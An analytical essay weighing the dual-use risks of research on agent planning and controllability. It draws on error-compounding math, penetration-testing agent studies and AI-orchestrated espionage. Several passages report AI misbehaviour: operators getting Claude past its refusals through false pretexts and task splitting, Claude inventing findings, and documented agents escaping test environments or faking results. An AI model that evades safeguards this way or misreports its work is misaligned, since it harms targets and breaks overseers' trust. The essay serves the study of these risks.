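The paper covers the harms of censorship, which withholds information, and manipulation, which distorts it. Since all alignment suppresses or changes some output, Ball and Hackemann need to define misuse. They include uses that violate internationally recognised human rights, and uses that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decisions. They focus on malicious governments and companies that train models, and set aside people who adapt existing models because they have fewer resources and less reach.

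They compare what an actor needs in order to control a model at three stages:

| | Filtering the training data | Alignment training afterwards | Controls while the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The initial training process | The model's weights | The running system |
| Computing resources | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
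| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

There are real cases of political control over training data, alignment training and models already in use. Chinese AI companies have filtered training data with lists of politically sensitive keywords, and the Communist Party's newspaper has built a dataset of approved text. For alignment training, China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Party. Elon Musk's company changed the hidden instructions of its chatbot Grok to bring its answers closer to his political views, and some of the changes also led it to praise Hitler. Journalists saw another model, Yi-large, produce an answer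 critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

These cases show that governments and companies do use such controls for political ends, but they are weaker evidence that alignment research made much difference. Keyword lists are older than language models, and anyone who runs a chatbot can rewrite its instructions. Ball and Hackemann mention Western models that censor themselves when prompted in Chinese, but they attribute this to censorship in the available training text, so it may not involve deliberate misuse of alignment. The required refusals are the clearest case of a safety technique being used for censorship.

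Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop. As reasons to continue it, they cite suicides linked to chatbots with poor or missing alignment, the help that unprotected models could give criminals and terrorists, and the greater damage a misaligned system could do as it works with less supervision. They call instead for disclosure and outside audits, tests for censorship that don't need the provider's cooperation, competition between models, public education, and research papers that discuss risks more seriously.

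Ball and Hackemann also consider two opposing views. One is that alignment research should stop, because adults can decide for themselves what to read, and nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for harmful content. On this view, ways around a model's safeguards protect people against censorship, much as private networks help them get around internet blocks. The other is that the risk is exaggerated, because governments can ban models they dislike, and because courts and laws restrain abuse in liberal democracies. They answer that legal protection depends on a state's willingness and ability to enforce it, even against foreign models. They don't answer the point about bans, but a fairly good answer is that a ban deprives the government's own economy of a useful tool, while a censored model lets the government keep the tool and suppress the criticism.

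### From censors to fraudsters and dictators

Some of this also applies to small operators who run agents. Many planning methods belong in the least demanding column of the table, because a scaffold like RunAgent needs only ordinary access to a model. This control is superficial, but that doesn't matter to a fraudster, because he doesn't want to get around his own instructions.

Most of the rest of Ball and Hackemann's account doesn't apply to small operators such as fraudsters. A provider can censor millions of conversations because people already use its model, while a fraudster has to find victims. Those victims didn't choose the model, so teaching users to choose carefully won't protect them. Competition between models might even make fraud easier, because a fraudster can try another model when one refuses. The provider, the main threat in their account, is also one of the few parties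 that can stop a fraudster who uses its servers. None of their cases involves an agent carrying out a long plan, so they don't help much in judging what a small operator would gain from better control.

Another argument, common on forums where alignment researchers write, is that research on controllability could remove a check on governments' power even if every agent worked as designed. Dictators have always depended on people who might disobey, leak secrets or do their jobs badly. Stalin could never be sure his subordinates were loyal, and East Germany's secret police relied on informants who could lie or change sides. A government with thousands of obedient agents would need fewer of these people.

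Large states can hire their own engineers, so one published planner probably makes little difference to them. This is a better reply to the argument that control research helps malicious operators than the usual one, which is that an AI system nobody controls could be worse than one a dictator controls. The usual reply may be true of very capable future systems, but it's a poor defence of a planner for agents that fail to keep to a spending limit after eight turns. The argument also doesn't apply to all safety research. For instance, a study that demonstrates a danger doesn't give anyone more control.

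### Why harmful tasks fail

A fraud that takes forty messages requires an agent to remember facts, use tools correctly and recover from mistakes, just as planning a trip does. There is some direct evidence that these ordinary abilities matter for harmful tasks. AgentHarm is a benchmark that gives agents harmful requests and simulated tools, and scores how much of each task they complete. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents that didn't refuse these requests generally went on to do what was asked. This suggests that once an agent doesn't refuse, its competence largely determines whether it completes the task. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tests more directly whether harmful and harmless tasks depend on the same abilities. It scores harmful and harmless versions of the same kinds of tasks as the agent's context fills up with other text.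 If they depend on the same abilities, the two scores should fall together.

However, nobody in these simulations is trying to stop the agent. A real fraud can fail because the model refuses, the provider closes the account, the bank blocks the payment or the victim becomes suspicious, and a better planner doesn't prevent any of these. If such obstacles stop nine frauds in ten, and a planner raises the agent's chance of completing its own steps from 36% to 82%, the overall success rate rises from 3.6% to 8.2%. The rate still more than doubles, but the gain is 4.6 percentage points instead of 46.

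Safeguards also stop harmless work. Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system on ordinary research questions and found that a provider's content filter had ended 26 of them. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated business software, and a safety filter declined 87.8% of one model's runs. Refusals therefore don't cleanly separate harmful tasks from harmless ones.

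### How errors compound

For an agent that gets each step right with probability p, with independent errors and no repairs, the chance of completing n steps is

P(success) = pⁿ

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The last column of the table uses s = 0.5.

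| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Length at which half of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | about 693 steps |

Raising per-step success from 95% to 99% multiplies the chance of completing a five-step task by 1.2, a 20-step task by 2.3 and a 100-step task by about 60. Among malicious operators, those with long plans therefore gain the most. The gain depends on the number of steps and not on the task's purpose, so harmless tasks of the same length benefit equally, and the office worker's 20-step booking also goes from a 36% chance of success to 82%.

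Real agents often do better than this. In Wan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of individual subtasks, so the formula predicts that it would complete about 35% of 20-subtask workflows, but it completed 72.7%. One reason is that the grading covered only the final result and the earlier results it depended on, so some mistakes didn't count. The other is that errors weren't independent, because a model that could handle the early parts of a workflow could usually handle the later parts.

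Suppose an agent attempts 20-step tasks and gets 99.9% of steps right on half of them and 90.1% on the other half, for an average of 95%. It completes 98% of the easier tasks and 12% of the harder ones, or 55% overall, compared with the 36% that the formula gives for the average. A better planner could still help with the harder tasks, but it could add almost nothing on the easier ones, whether they are harmful or harmless.

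Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached, told them which words to look up, and asked them to keep a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step but made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of its runs. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps, models made more mistakes afterwards, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned before answering didn't become more error-prone in this way, so ordinary progress in models has already removed some of the unreliability the argument relies on.

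*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that success falls faster than a constant error rate would predict because agents cannot recover from early mistakes. But that prediction already assumes no recovery, so the faster fall must have another cause, such as early errors making later ones more likely.

Researchers still disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant risk for each minute the task would take a human. An agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. In 2026, Ord concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data, success rates on tasks of different lengths, can't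 settle this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a risk that falls during every task.

Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. Zhao analysed such runs from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and found some evidence against a falling risk for five leading models. The result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data and, in a newer set of runs, also on how METR obtained the human times. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reasonably treats independent compounding as a useful baseline rather than an established law.

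Repair is easier to add to the formula. If an agent notices and fixes a share r of its errors before they do damage, its effective success rate per step is

q = p + (1 − p)·r

An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs half of its errors completes 60% of 20-step tasks. If it repairs four-fifths of its errors, it completes 82%, the same as an agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nothing. Wang, Wen and colleagues found little successful repair in their sample. In 31% of the runs, a problem was flagged but no response removed the mistake. However, they studied only failed runs, so their sample excludes the runs that repair had saved.

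Researchers can also lower the error rate on each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) does this by splitting a task into the smallest possible pieces, so that the model handles only one at a time. Under the simple formula, an even chance of completing a million steps requires an error rate of at most about one in 1.4 million steps. The method would help any operator whose task can be split into pieces that small.

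### How much protection unreliability gives

An operator who can retry doesn't need a reliable agent. If each attempt succeeds 36% of the time and attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern across 19 models. Given five attempts per task, the weakest model succeeded at least once on 85.4% of tasks and the strongest on 92.3%. When all five attempts had to succeed, the scores ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. Reliability therefore matters most to operators who could be harmed by a single failure, such as the office worker whose agent might pay for the wrong ticket.

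*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) points out that an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to guard against every attack, so attackers care more about scale and defenders about reliability. If so, better planners might help defenders more than attackers. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) also describes contests in which agents attacked and defended the same systems under equal conditions, and the attackers' supposed advantage wasn't inevitable.

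*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that failed attempts can reveal an attacker's intentions, infrastructure and abilities. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) considers the view that attackers will avoid unreliable agents for reasons like these, but replies that criminals have adopted imperfect tools before. Early phishing kits, which help people set up fake login pages, often failed but still made money at scale.

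How much a better planner helps the fraudster depends on what happens when an attempt fails. Suppose his agent contacts 1,000 people, and each conversation takes 20 steps. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets through about 360 conversations without a mistake. At 99%, it gets through about 820. The worse agent would have to contact about 2,300 people to match that, so the better planner saves him roughly 1,300 attempts. That saving is worth very little if an attempt costs a few cents and nobody reports the failures, but it could be worth a lot if every botched conversation might lead to a police report or a closed account.

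An agent's unreliability protects most against crimes that require secrecy, a particular victim or a long series of steps that can't be retried. It protects much less against mass fraud. It can also hurt victims, since an agent that loses track of its instructions during a crime may do damage the criminal never intended.

### Who gets a published method

Anyone can read a published paper, but applying its method may take skill, computing power or access to a model's weights. A fraudster with an ordinary account at a model provider could more easily copy a scaffold from public code than reproduce a training method. The marginal risk of publication is lower still if he can already get a similar planner elsewhere.

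In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023), Charlie Steiner compares research to the technology tree in a strategy game, where each discovery makes others easier to reach. Some branches lead to safe superintelligent AI and others to dangerous AI. Whether a discovery helps depends on what it makes possible and what other people will do with it. He suggests that researchers ask whether others would want to use their work, and how those people could use it for purposes unrelated to alignment.

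Steiner distinguishes two ways this can happen. Other people may want a technique for what it was designed to do. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and proved very useful commercially. Or they may take one part of a larger safety plan, such as robustness to unusual inputs, and ignore the rest. A planner can be dual-use in both ways. The fraudster wants an agent that follows its plan, which is what the planner is for, and he can leave out any approval steps or monitoring its designers intended to go with it.

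Steiner finds the first kind somewhat less worrying, because a technique that makes bad AI feasible should also work for making good AI. But by "bad AI" he means a system whose own goals are bad. When a person uses a planner to commit fraud, the victims are not helped by the fact that the same planner works well for honest people.

Steiner argues that one more paper can make a difference even though many people work on AI. He counted only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at ICML in 2022, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of that work. He guesses that a researcher's effective competition is even smaller, perhaps ten, because few people study the kind of robustness that matters for superintelligent AI. That smaller estimate doesn't transfer well to research on planners. Companies already want agents that complete long office tasks, and a fraudster can use the same agents,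 so the competition is probably much larger.

Secrecy has limited use here. Steiner thinks researchers should mostly avoid work that would be harmful for others to know about, and that secrets lose their value quickly. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers could share some dual-use findings only with people who build safeguards, but acknowledge that this makes the work harder to check and extend, and will often be inappropriate. Restricted sharing suits a planner particularly badly, because most of the benefit comes from ordinary people using the planner.

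Some alignment researchers argue that companies quickly adopt any method that makes AI do what users want, because it makes products more useful and speeds up the companies' own programming. Research on control may then accelerate the deployment of AI in general, including systems that aren't safe enough. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" between very unreliable systems, which are too risky for even a selfish developer to release, and very reliable ones, which are mostly safe for everyone. In this valley, a developer may profit from releasing a system even though the expected harm to other people outweighs the benefits.

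Faster deployment can give the public and regulators experience with AI while systems are still fairly weak, so it isn't always bad. Misuse also depends on how someone gets access to a planner. A fraudster who rents an agent from a company gets a polished planner without building one, but the company can watch for fraud and close his account. If he runs published code with an open-weight model, he must do more of the work himself, but no provider can cut him off.

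## Evidence from security testing and a reported cyberattack

Giving criminals a better planner and measuring the harm would be unethical, so penetration testing is the nearest substitute. Authorised testers take much the same steps as a real attacker: they survey the target, find a weakness, get in, and see how far the access extends. Because the work involves many steps that depend on each other, any benefit of better planning for harmful tasks should show up in it. Researchers have added planners to agents that do penetration testing and measured what changed.

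### CheckMate

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, built a system called CheckMate that puts a classical planner in charge of an LLM agent. Ordinary classical planning requires someone to write down what every action will do. A tester can't do this, because the point of examining a system is to find out what is there. CheckMate therefore leaves the effects of some actions blank until the agent has tried them. In each round:

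1. the planner lists the actions that the known facts allow;
2. a language model picks one of them;
3. an agent carries it out;
4. ordinary software or a language model turns the result into new facts for the planner.

The loop ends when the system reaches its goal or runs out of actions. The planner stores the plan, so the agent doesn't have to keep track of it. The same loop would suit the office worker's trip, where her agent can't know which trains have seats until it searches. The researchers separately wrote the part specific to security, a library of ready-made actions for specialist tools.

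The researchers tested CheckMate on 120 targets, sampled at random from a public collection of deliberately vulnerable software. The main comparison was with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no added security features. CheckMate gained working access to 88% of the targets. The abstract claims an improvement in success rates of "over 20%", but the paper doesn't specify whether this is relative or in percentage points, and it shows Claude Code's own rate only on a chart. If the claim refers to the 88% figure, Claude Code got into at most about 73% of the targets if the improvement is relative, or 68% if it is in percentage points. Both estimates suggest that an agent without the planner already succeeded most of the time.

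CheckMate's savings in cost and time are clearer. On 20 tasks that both CheckMate and Claude Code could complete, CheckMate averaged $0.68 and 7.75 minutes per task. That is 53% less money and 54% less time than Claude Code, which implies that Claude Code averaged about $1.45 and 17 minutes.

To measure stability, the researchers ran each task three times and counted those on which every attempt succeeded. CheckMate scored 100% and Claude Code 75%. The sample can't have included all 120 targets, because CheckMate failed on 12% of those. It was probably the same 20 tasks, in which case Claude Code failed at least once on five of them. CheckMate's costs also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 13% of the average, compared with 45% for Claude Code. These results show that the planner made the agent steadier on tasks it could already do, but they provide little evidence about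 harder targets.

In one example, CheckMate needed three steps and Claude Code needed 26. Claude Code surveyed the target several times with different settings, set up tools and then abandoned them, and switched between several approaches before one worked.

A further experiment on 20 tasks tried two cheaper ways to improve Claude Code. One version kept a structured plan in a file and updated it after every step. The other could search a large collection of information about security tools. Wang, Shi and colleagues report these medians:

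| System | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $1.43 | 12.7 minutes |
| Claude Code with a plan file | $1.11 | 10.6 minutes |
| Claude Code with searchable tool information | $0.86 | 11.8 minutes |
| CheckMate | $0.56 | 6.9 minutes |

All four eventually got in. Information about tools saved more money than a plan file the agent kept for itself, but the plan file saved slightly more time. CheckMate did better than both, but it has a planner and a library of actions. No version had the library without the planner, so the experiment can't show how much of CheckMate's advantage came from planning.

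The choice of model mattered a great deal. Claude Code running on o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, never confirmed a specific weakness in any target. Sonnet 4.5 did no better in a different scaffold. The older security systems also ran on o4-mini, so their poor results aren't good evidence that their planners were bad.

### Why testing agents fail

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) began by studying why agents fail. They found 28 candidate systems, judged that ten met their criteria, and tested five on 104 short web tasks, 13 machines that the agent had to take over completely, and a simulated company network of five computers. Two researchers then independently classified the causes of 200 failed runs, 40 from each system, before settling their disagreements.

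Capability gaps caused 42% of the failed runs. In these, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool, used one wrongly or misread its output. The other 58% were planning failures, in which the agent had the tools and knowledge it needed but used them badly. It forgot something it had found earlier (18% of all failures), committed too soon to one approach (16%), misjudged when to stop gathering information and act (12%), or completed separate stages without connecting them (12%).

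The main cause of failure depended on the length of the task. Capability gaps caused 68% of failures on the web tasks, which usually take one to three steps, while planning problems caused 79% on the company network, where an attack takes five to ten. This fairly directly supports the claim that agents fail at long harmful tasks for the same reasons they fail at long harmless ones, since agents doing office work also forget earlier findings and persist with bad approaches.

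Deng and colleagues think that the planning failures have a common cause, which is that agents can't tell how difficult their current approach is. Their own system, PentestGPT v2, gives each approach a difficulty score:

D = 0.3·H + 0.3·(1 − E) + 0.2·C + 0.2·(1 − S)

All four inputs run from 0 to 1. H is the estimated number of steps remaining, compared with the other approaches. E is the strength of the evidence that the approach will work, C is the share of the model's context already in use, and S is the success rate on this approach so far. The agent proceeds when the score is low and gathers more information when it is high. If the score stays very high after several attempts, the agent drops the approach.

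The formula contains nothing specific to security. Suppose the office worker's agent keeps trying a rail website that times out, and H is 0.6, E is 0.3, C is 0.4 and S is 0.2. The difficulty score is 0.18 + 0.21 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.63. PentestGPT v2 treats anything above 0.6 as high, so the agent would look for another ticket seller instead of trying the site again.

The system then uses these scores in a tree search related to the method Alrashedy and colleagues used for the board game Risk. It also needs the model to estimate H, but models' absolute estimates are poor. In a pilot study, the estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, but they ranked approaches in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.71. PentestGPT v2 therefore uses the estimates only to compare approaches.

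The paper's introduction reports that adding difficulty assessment cut planning failures from 58% to 27% and left capability gaps unchanged at 42%. These can't both be shares of the remaining failures, because 27% and 42% don't add up to 100%. They are probably shares of the original failures. Of every 100, 58 came from planning and 42 from capability gaps, and difficulty assessment reduced the 58 to 27. Total failures would then fall by 31%, which is a good result but smaller than "58% to 27%" suggests. The paper's results don't describe the experiment behind this figure, so the tests of separate components are better evidence.

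### How much the planner contributed

Deng and colleagues started with a bare agent running on GPT-5.2 and added components one at a time:

| Configuration | Web tasks completed | Machines taken over (of 13) | Network computers compromised (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Plus better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Plus difficulty-aware planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Plus external memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

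On the web tasks, the planner accounted for 9 of the 31 points gained, fewer than the tools did. On the network, better tools alone made no difference, and the planner and the memory each added one computer to the number taken over. This fits the failure analysis, since planning mattered most where the tasks were longest. But one computer is a very small effect, and the number taken over varied by about one between repeated runs. The order of the additions also matters, because the memory might have helped less without a planner to use it, or the planner might have helped more if it had been added after the memory.

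The headline comparison in the paper's introduction is less informative because the two systems used different models. PentestGPT v2 scored 91% on the web tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, while the best older system scored 61% with GPT-5.2. But the difference in models hardly affects the result. PentestGPT v2 led by 31 points when both systems used Opus 4.5 (91% to 60%) and by 24 when both used GPT-5.2 (85% to 61%). Both headline scores were the best of three trials, and the averages were 89% and 59%.

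More importantly, the older systems kept their original ways of using tools, so the lead reflects better tools and memory as well as better planning. With the same model, the bare agent scored 54% and four older systems, each with its own planning scheme, scored 50% to 61%, so some published planners apparently add very little.

### When the models improve

The same study contains evidence that a better scaffold doesn't give attackers a lasting advantage. The five older systems completed between 27% and 39% of the web tasks with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues argue that the older designs mostly made up for weaknesses that newer models don't have. One design, for example, summarised earlier work because models could only take in a limited amount of text.

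The paper says the gaps between systems shrank by more than half, which exaggerates the change. The gap between the best and worst systems fell from 12 percentage points to 9. It halved only as a share of the worst system's score, which had itself risen by nearly half. With GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode, the scores of four of the five systems still spanned 11 points. On the 13 machines, Deng and colleagues report that the range narrowed from 4–6 to 7–8, but this leaves out a specialist system that stayed at 4. With that system included, the range widened to 4–8.

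The model affected the scores more than the choice among these scaffolds did. The worst system with GPT-5 completed slightly more web tasks than the best system with GPT-4o. An attacker would have gained more by keeping an old scaffold and waiting for a new model than by keeping the old model and switching to the best scaffold available.

*Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) takes this further by testing agents with no security-specific scaffold at all. It ran Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, on the same 104 web tasks:

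| Model | Plain Codex, average of two runs | Security-specific systems with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 40–49% for the five older systems; 76.9% for MAPTA, a newer multi-agent system |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 85% for PentestGPT v2, or 83% on average |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | No matching result |

With GPT-5.2, PentestGPT v2, including its tools, planner and memory, scored only three to five points higher than an ordinary coding agent, so the bare agent in Deng and colleagues' own experiment was evidently a weak baseline. With GPT-5.5, plain Codex slightly exceeded PentestGPT v2's best score of 91%, which came from an older model. Adding security instructions to Codex's prompt made it perform worse, so a scaffold's benefit doesn't come simply from telling the model to act like a security expert.

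These comparisons are rough because the researchers didn't rerun the specialised systems, they had to repair about 40 of the targets before using them, and the GPT-5.5 agent had a larger budget. The larger budget probably doesn't explain much of its performance, since the agent still solved 89 of the 104 tasks within the original limit of $0.75 each. Better scaffolds can also save money. MAPTA reported a cost of $0.21 per task, compared with $0.27 for plain Codex.

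For short web tasks, most of an attacker's ability comes from a general model and an ordinary coding agent, and a planning paper adds a little. The results don't show whether this holds for longer tasks, because *Baselines Before Architecture* didn't test the five-computer network, where planning seemed to matter most. Deng and colleagues expect long-range planning to remain a problem however good models become, because the problem comes from the structure of the task. This prediction is still fairly speculative, since their evidence is an improvement of one or two computers on one simulated network.

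### The GTG-1002 campaign

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days.

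The group had built a scaffold around Claude that divided each operation into small technical tasks, gave them to separate agents, recorded progress, and controlled when the operation moved to the next phase. Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms, and each task looked harmless on its own.

People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from surveying a system to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. These approval points resemble the office worker's rule that her agent must not pay before she agrees. A malicious operator also wants to make the important decisions himself, and a scaffold that pauses for approval at the right moment lets him do so.

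The campaign supports part of the previous section's argument, since a serious attacker found it worthwhile to build software that held an agent to a multi-stage plan. But the group built that software itself and relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and the report doesn't mention any published planner. This fits the view that well-resourced states can hire their own engineers, so the case is weak evidence that publishing a planner makes a difference to them. Publication might matter more to smaller groups. Anthropic says that groups with less experience and fewer resources can now potentially carry out large-scale attacks of this kind.

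Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, but many outsiders were unconvinced. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some security researchers called the account "made up" and others thought the company had overstated the incident. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers similar objections. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, experts say Anthropic probably played down the human contribution, and some suspect the claim was marketing. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that experts disagree about how autonomous the operation was.

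Readers have good reason to treat the estimate cautiously. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. Thousands of requests, at several per second, show that software was sending them, but simple scripts can also work at that speed. Anthropic can see only what happened on its own service, so if the operators also did work elsewhere, its estimate of the AI's share would be too high. The report also contains no logs or technical indicators that outsiders could compare with their own records.

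Even if the 90% figure is accurate, the operation might have failed without its human operators if their 10% of the work included choosing the targets and catching the agent's mistakes. The dispute is therefore mostly about how close the attack was to full autonomy. The group's scaffold would show that attackers value control over agents even if the AI had done only half the work.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

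Planning research could reduce this obstacle. CheckMate and PentestGPT v2 both store facts outside the model and update them with tool results. PentestGPT v2 also gives more weight to a login the agent has used successfully than to a guess. However, a language model still interprets some of the results, so false claims can be stored as facts. Neither study measured how often this happened.

Anthropic's statement that fabrication is an obstacle dates from November 2025, and models have improved since. *Baselines Before Architecture* provides newer, partial evidence. Each target in its tests contained a new random code that the agent had to produce, so an agent could not pass by inventing a success. GPT-5.5's 92.3% success rate shows that fabrication no longer prevents success on most short web tasks. In espionage, no hidden code confirms that a stolen document is valuable, so an agent might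 still mislead its operator about the document's value, but this possibility is too uncertain to count as a safeguard.

### What the researchers released

In the CheckMate paper's short ethics statement, Wang, Shi and colleagues say that all the techniques and systems involved are publicly accessible, that they developed no attacks on previously unknown weaknesses, and that they ran every experiment in an authorised virtual environment. They also promise to tell service providers how attackers could use the providers' products, and say they don't endorse misuse. The paper describes the planning algorithm but doesn't announce a release of the code.

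The statement addresses the concern that the paper might teach new attacks, but not the paper's main result, that a planner can halve the time and cost of attacks that are already possible. A malicious operator could get the same saving, even though the underlying techniques are already public.

Deng and colleagues, by contrast, released PentestGPT v2's implementation, tool interfaces and evaluation scripts through an anonymous repository. Their paper has no ethics section. It explains why defenders need automation, citing an estimated global shortage of 4.7 million security professionals, but it doesn't weigh the benefit to defenders against the risk of misuse.

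In August 2026, Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026) described an open-source version of PentestGPT that runs without a human in the loop. It is unclear whether this version includes the difficulty-aware planner. It directs Claude Code or Codex, and both require users to log in, so Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse requests or close accounts. An operator who adapted the code to an open-weight model would avoid those controls, but the tool might perform much worse.

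Withholding code makes it harder for other researchers to compare systems. Wang, Shi and colleagues left several rival systems out of their comparison because they couldn't reproduce the results without the code. Researchers can also release only part of their material. The *Baselines Before Architecture* team released its test software, prompts, results and two redacted examples, but withheld the full logs to avoid distributing a large collection of working attacks. This lets other researchers check most of the findings and gives attackers less they can use directly. The decision was easier for this team than it would have been for Deng and colleagues, because the team hadn't built a new attack system.

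### From test ranges to real attackers

Most differences between these tests and real attacks make the agents look more dangerous than they are. Every target in a benchmark has a weakness, usually with a known way in, whereas a real system may have none that the agent can find. Each of CheckMate's targets was a single vulnerable application, so the tests gave little evidence of whether an agent could move through an organisation after the first break-in. None of the benchmarks included staff who might notice an intruder and respond. Deng and colleagues warn that their agent can't tell real weaknesses from the convincing decoys that defenders can plant. They also left out attacks that depend on deceiving people or last several weeks.

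The models may also have seen the answers in training, because the 13 machines in Deng and colleagues' test have public solutions. To check, the researchers entered PentestGPT v2 in a live hacking competition where the machines were newly released. It compromised 10 of the competition's 13 machines and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants, so memorised solutions can't explain all of its success. But it solved neither of the two machines in the hardest category. In the earlier tests, it also gave up on a machine with an undocumented custom protocol, because repeated failures made the problem look impossible. A planner that drops difficult approaches saves time on familiar problems but can make an agent quit too early on new ones.

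The tests also leave out the model's provider. GTG-1002 misled Claude for a while, but its sustained activity eventually exposed the group, and it lost its accounts. If a provider catches most campaigns within days, an agent's score in a private test range overstates what an attacker can do with the agent, unless the attacker runs an open-weight model independently.

The tests may understate planners' usefulness in one respect, because a mistake in a test range only wastes time and computing, while a mistake in a real network can alert the defenders. If each step had a 2% chance of raising an alarm, an attack with three steps would have about a 6% chance of raising one, and an attack with 26 steps would have a 41% chance. In CheckMate's own example, both agents got in, so a test that counted only successes would have scored them equally. Against a watchful defender, the agent with the planner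 could have had a much better chance of staying hidden. But Wang, Shi and colleagues didn't measure how likely each step was to be noticed, and a few noisy steps could be more likely to alert a defender than many quiet ones.

None of these experiments measured uplift for a person. They compared one agent with another, and skilled researchers set up both. A novice might gain much more from a planner than an expert who already knows what to try next, or might gain nothing because he can't get the system to run. Testing this would require giving people with different levels of skill the same targets, assigning the planner to a random half of them, and comparing how far each group got.

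## The argument that better control prevents more harm

People who defend research on controllable planning argue that agents already cause harm their operators never wanted, and that more control should prevent some of it. They also argue that withholding the methods would hurt honest users a lot but barely hinder malicious ones. Ordinary users would go on losing money and files to agents that forget instructions, while a determined attacker would build his own planner, as the GTG-1002 group built its own scaffold.

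There is good evidence that agents cause unwanted harm. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. These are collected cases, so they can't show how often agents go wrong. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that an agent may also repeat a mistake before anyone notices. Their illustrations include an agent that deletes files still in use because they match the word "old".

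The claim that attackers will build their own planners also applies to legitimate developers. If a state's hackers can write a planner, so can a large AI company, and its customers will get one whether or not a university publishes its own. Publication makes the most difference to people without engineers, such as a small travel firm that assembles its own booking agent or a fraudster who works alone.

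### Controllability as a separate goal

Li and colleagues argue in a May 2026 position paper that AI safety needs controllability as well as alignment. They use "alignment" to mean shaping what a model does by default, and "controllability" to mean people's ability to stop or restrict the system when its default behaviour isn't good enough. Suppose the office worker's agent is about to pay for her train when she learns that the conference has moved. An aligned agent has probably chosen a sensible train, while a controllable one stops when she tells it to and doesn't look for another way to finish the booking.

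They list five properties that a controllable system should have:

- **Authority:** when instructions conflict, the higher-ranking one wins. Her employer's ban on flights overrides her own request for one.
- **Interruptibility:** a stop signal ends the whole run, including any work the agent has passed to other agents.
- **Runtime enforceability:** the system blocks a forbidden payment when the agent attempts it, instead of relying on training to make the attempt unlikely.
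- **Persistence:** a restriction still applies forty steps later, even if a web page tells the agent to ignore it.
- **Auditability:** a log shows which restrictions applied and what the system did about them.

Li and colleagues want evaluators to report whether people can stop, override, redirect, constrain and audit a system, in addition to how often it refuses or produces harmful text. They also sketch a control layer that every tool call would have to pass through, but they describe it as a design target and haven't built it.

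Planning methods help with only part of this list. A planner that keeps the budget in force for forty steps provides persistence, and enforced execution can block a forbidden step, but neither establishes an authority above the operator. The paper therefore supports research on binding limits more directly than research on planners.

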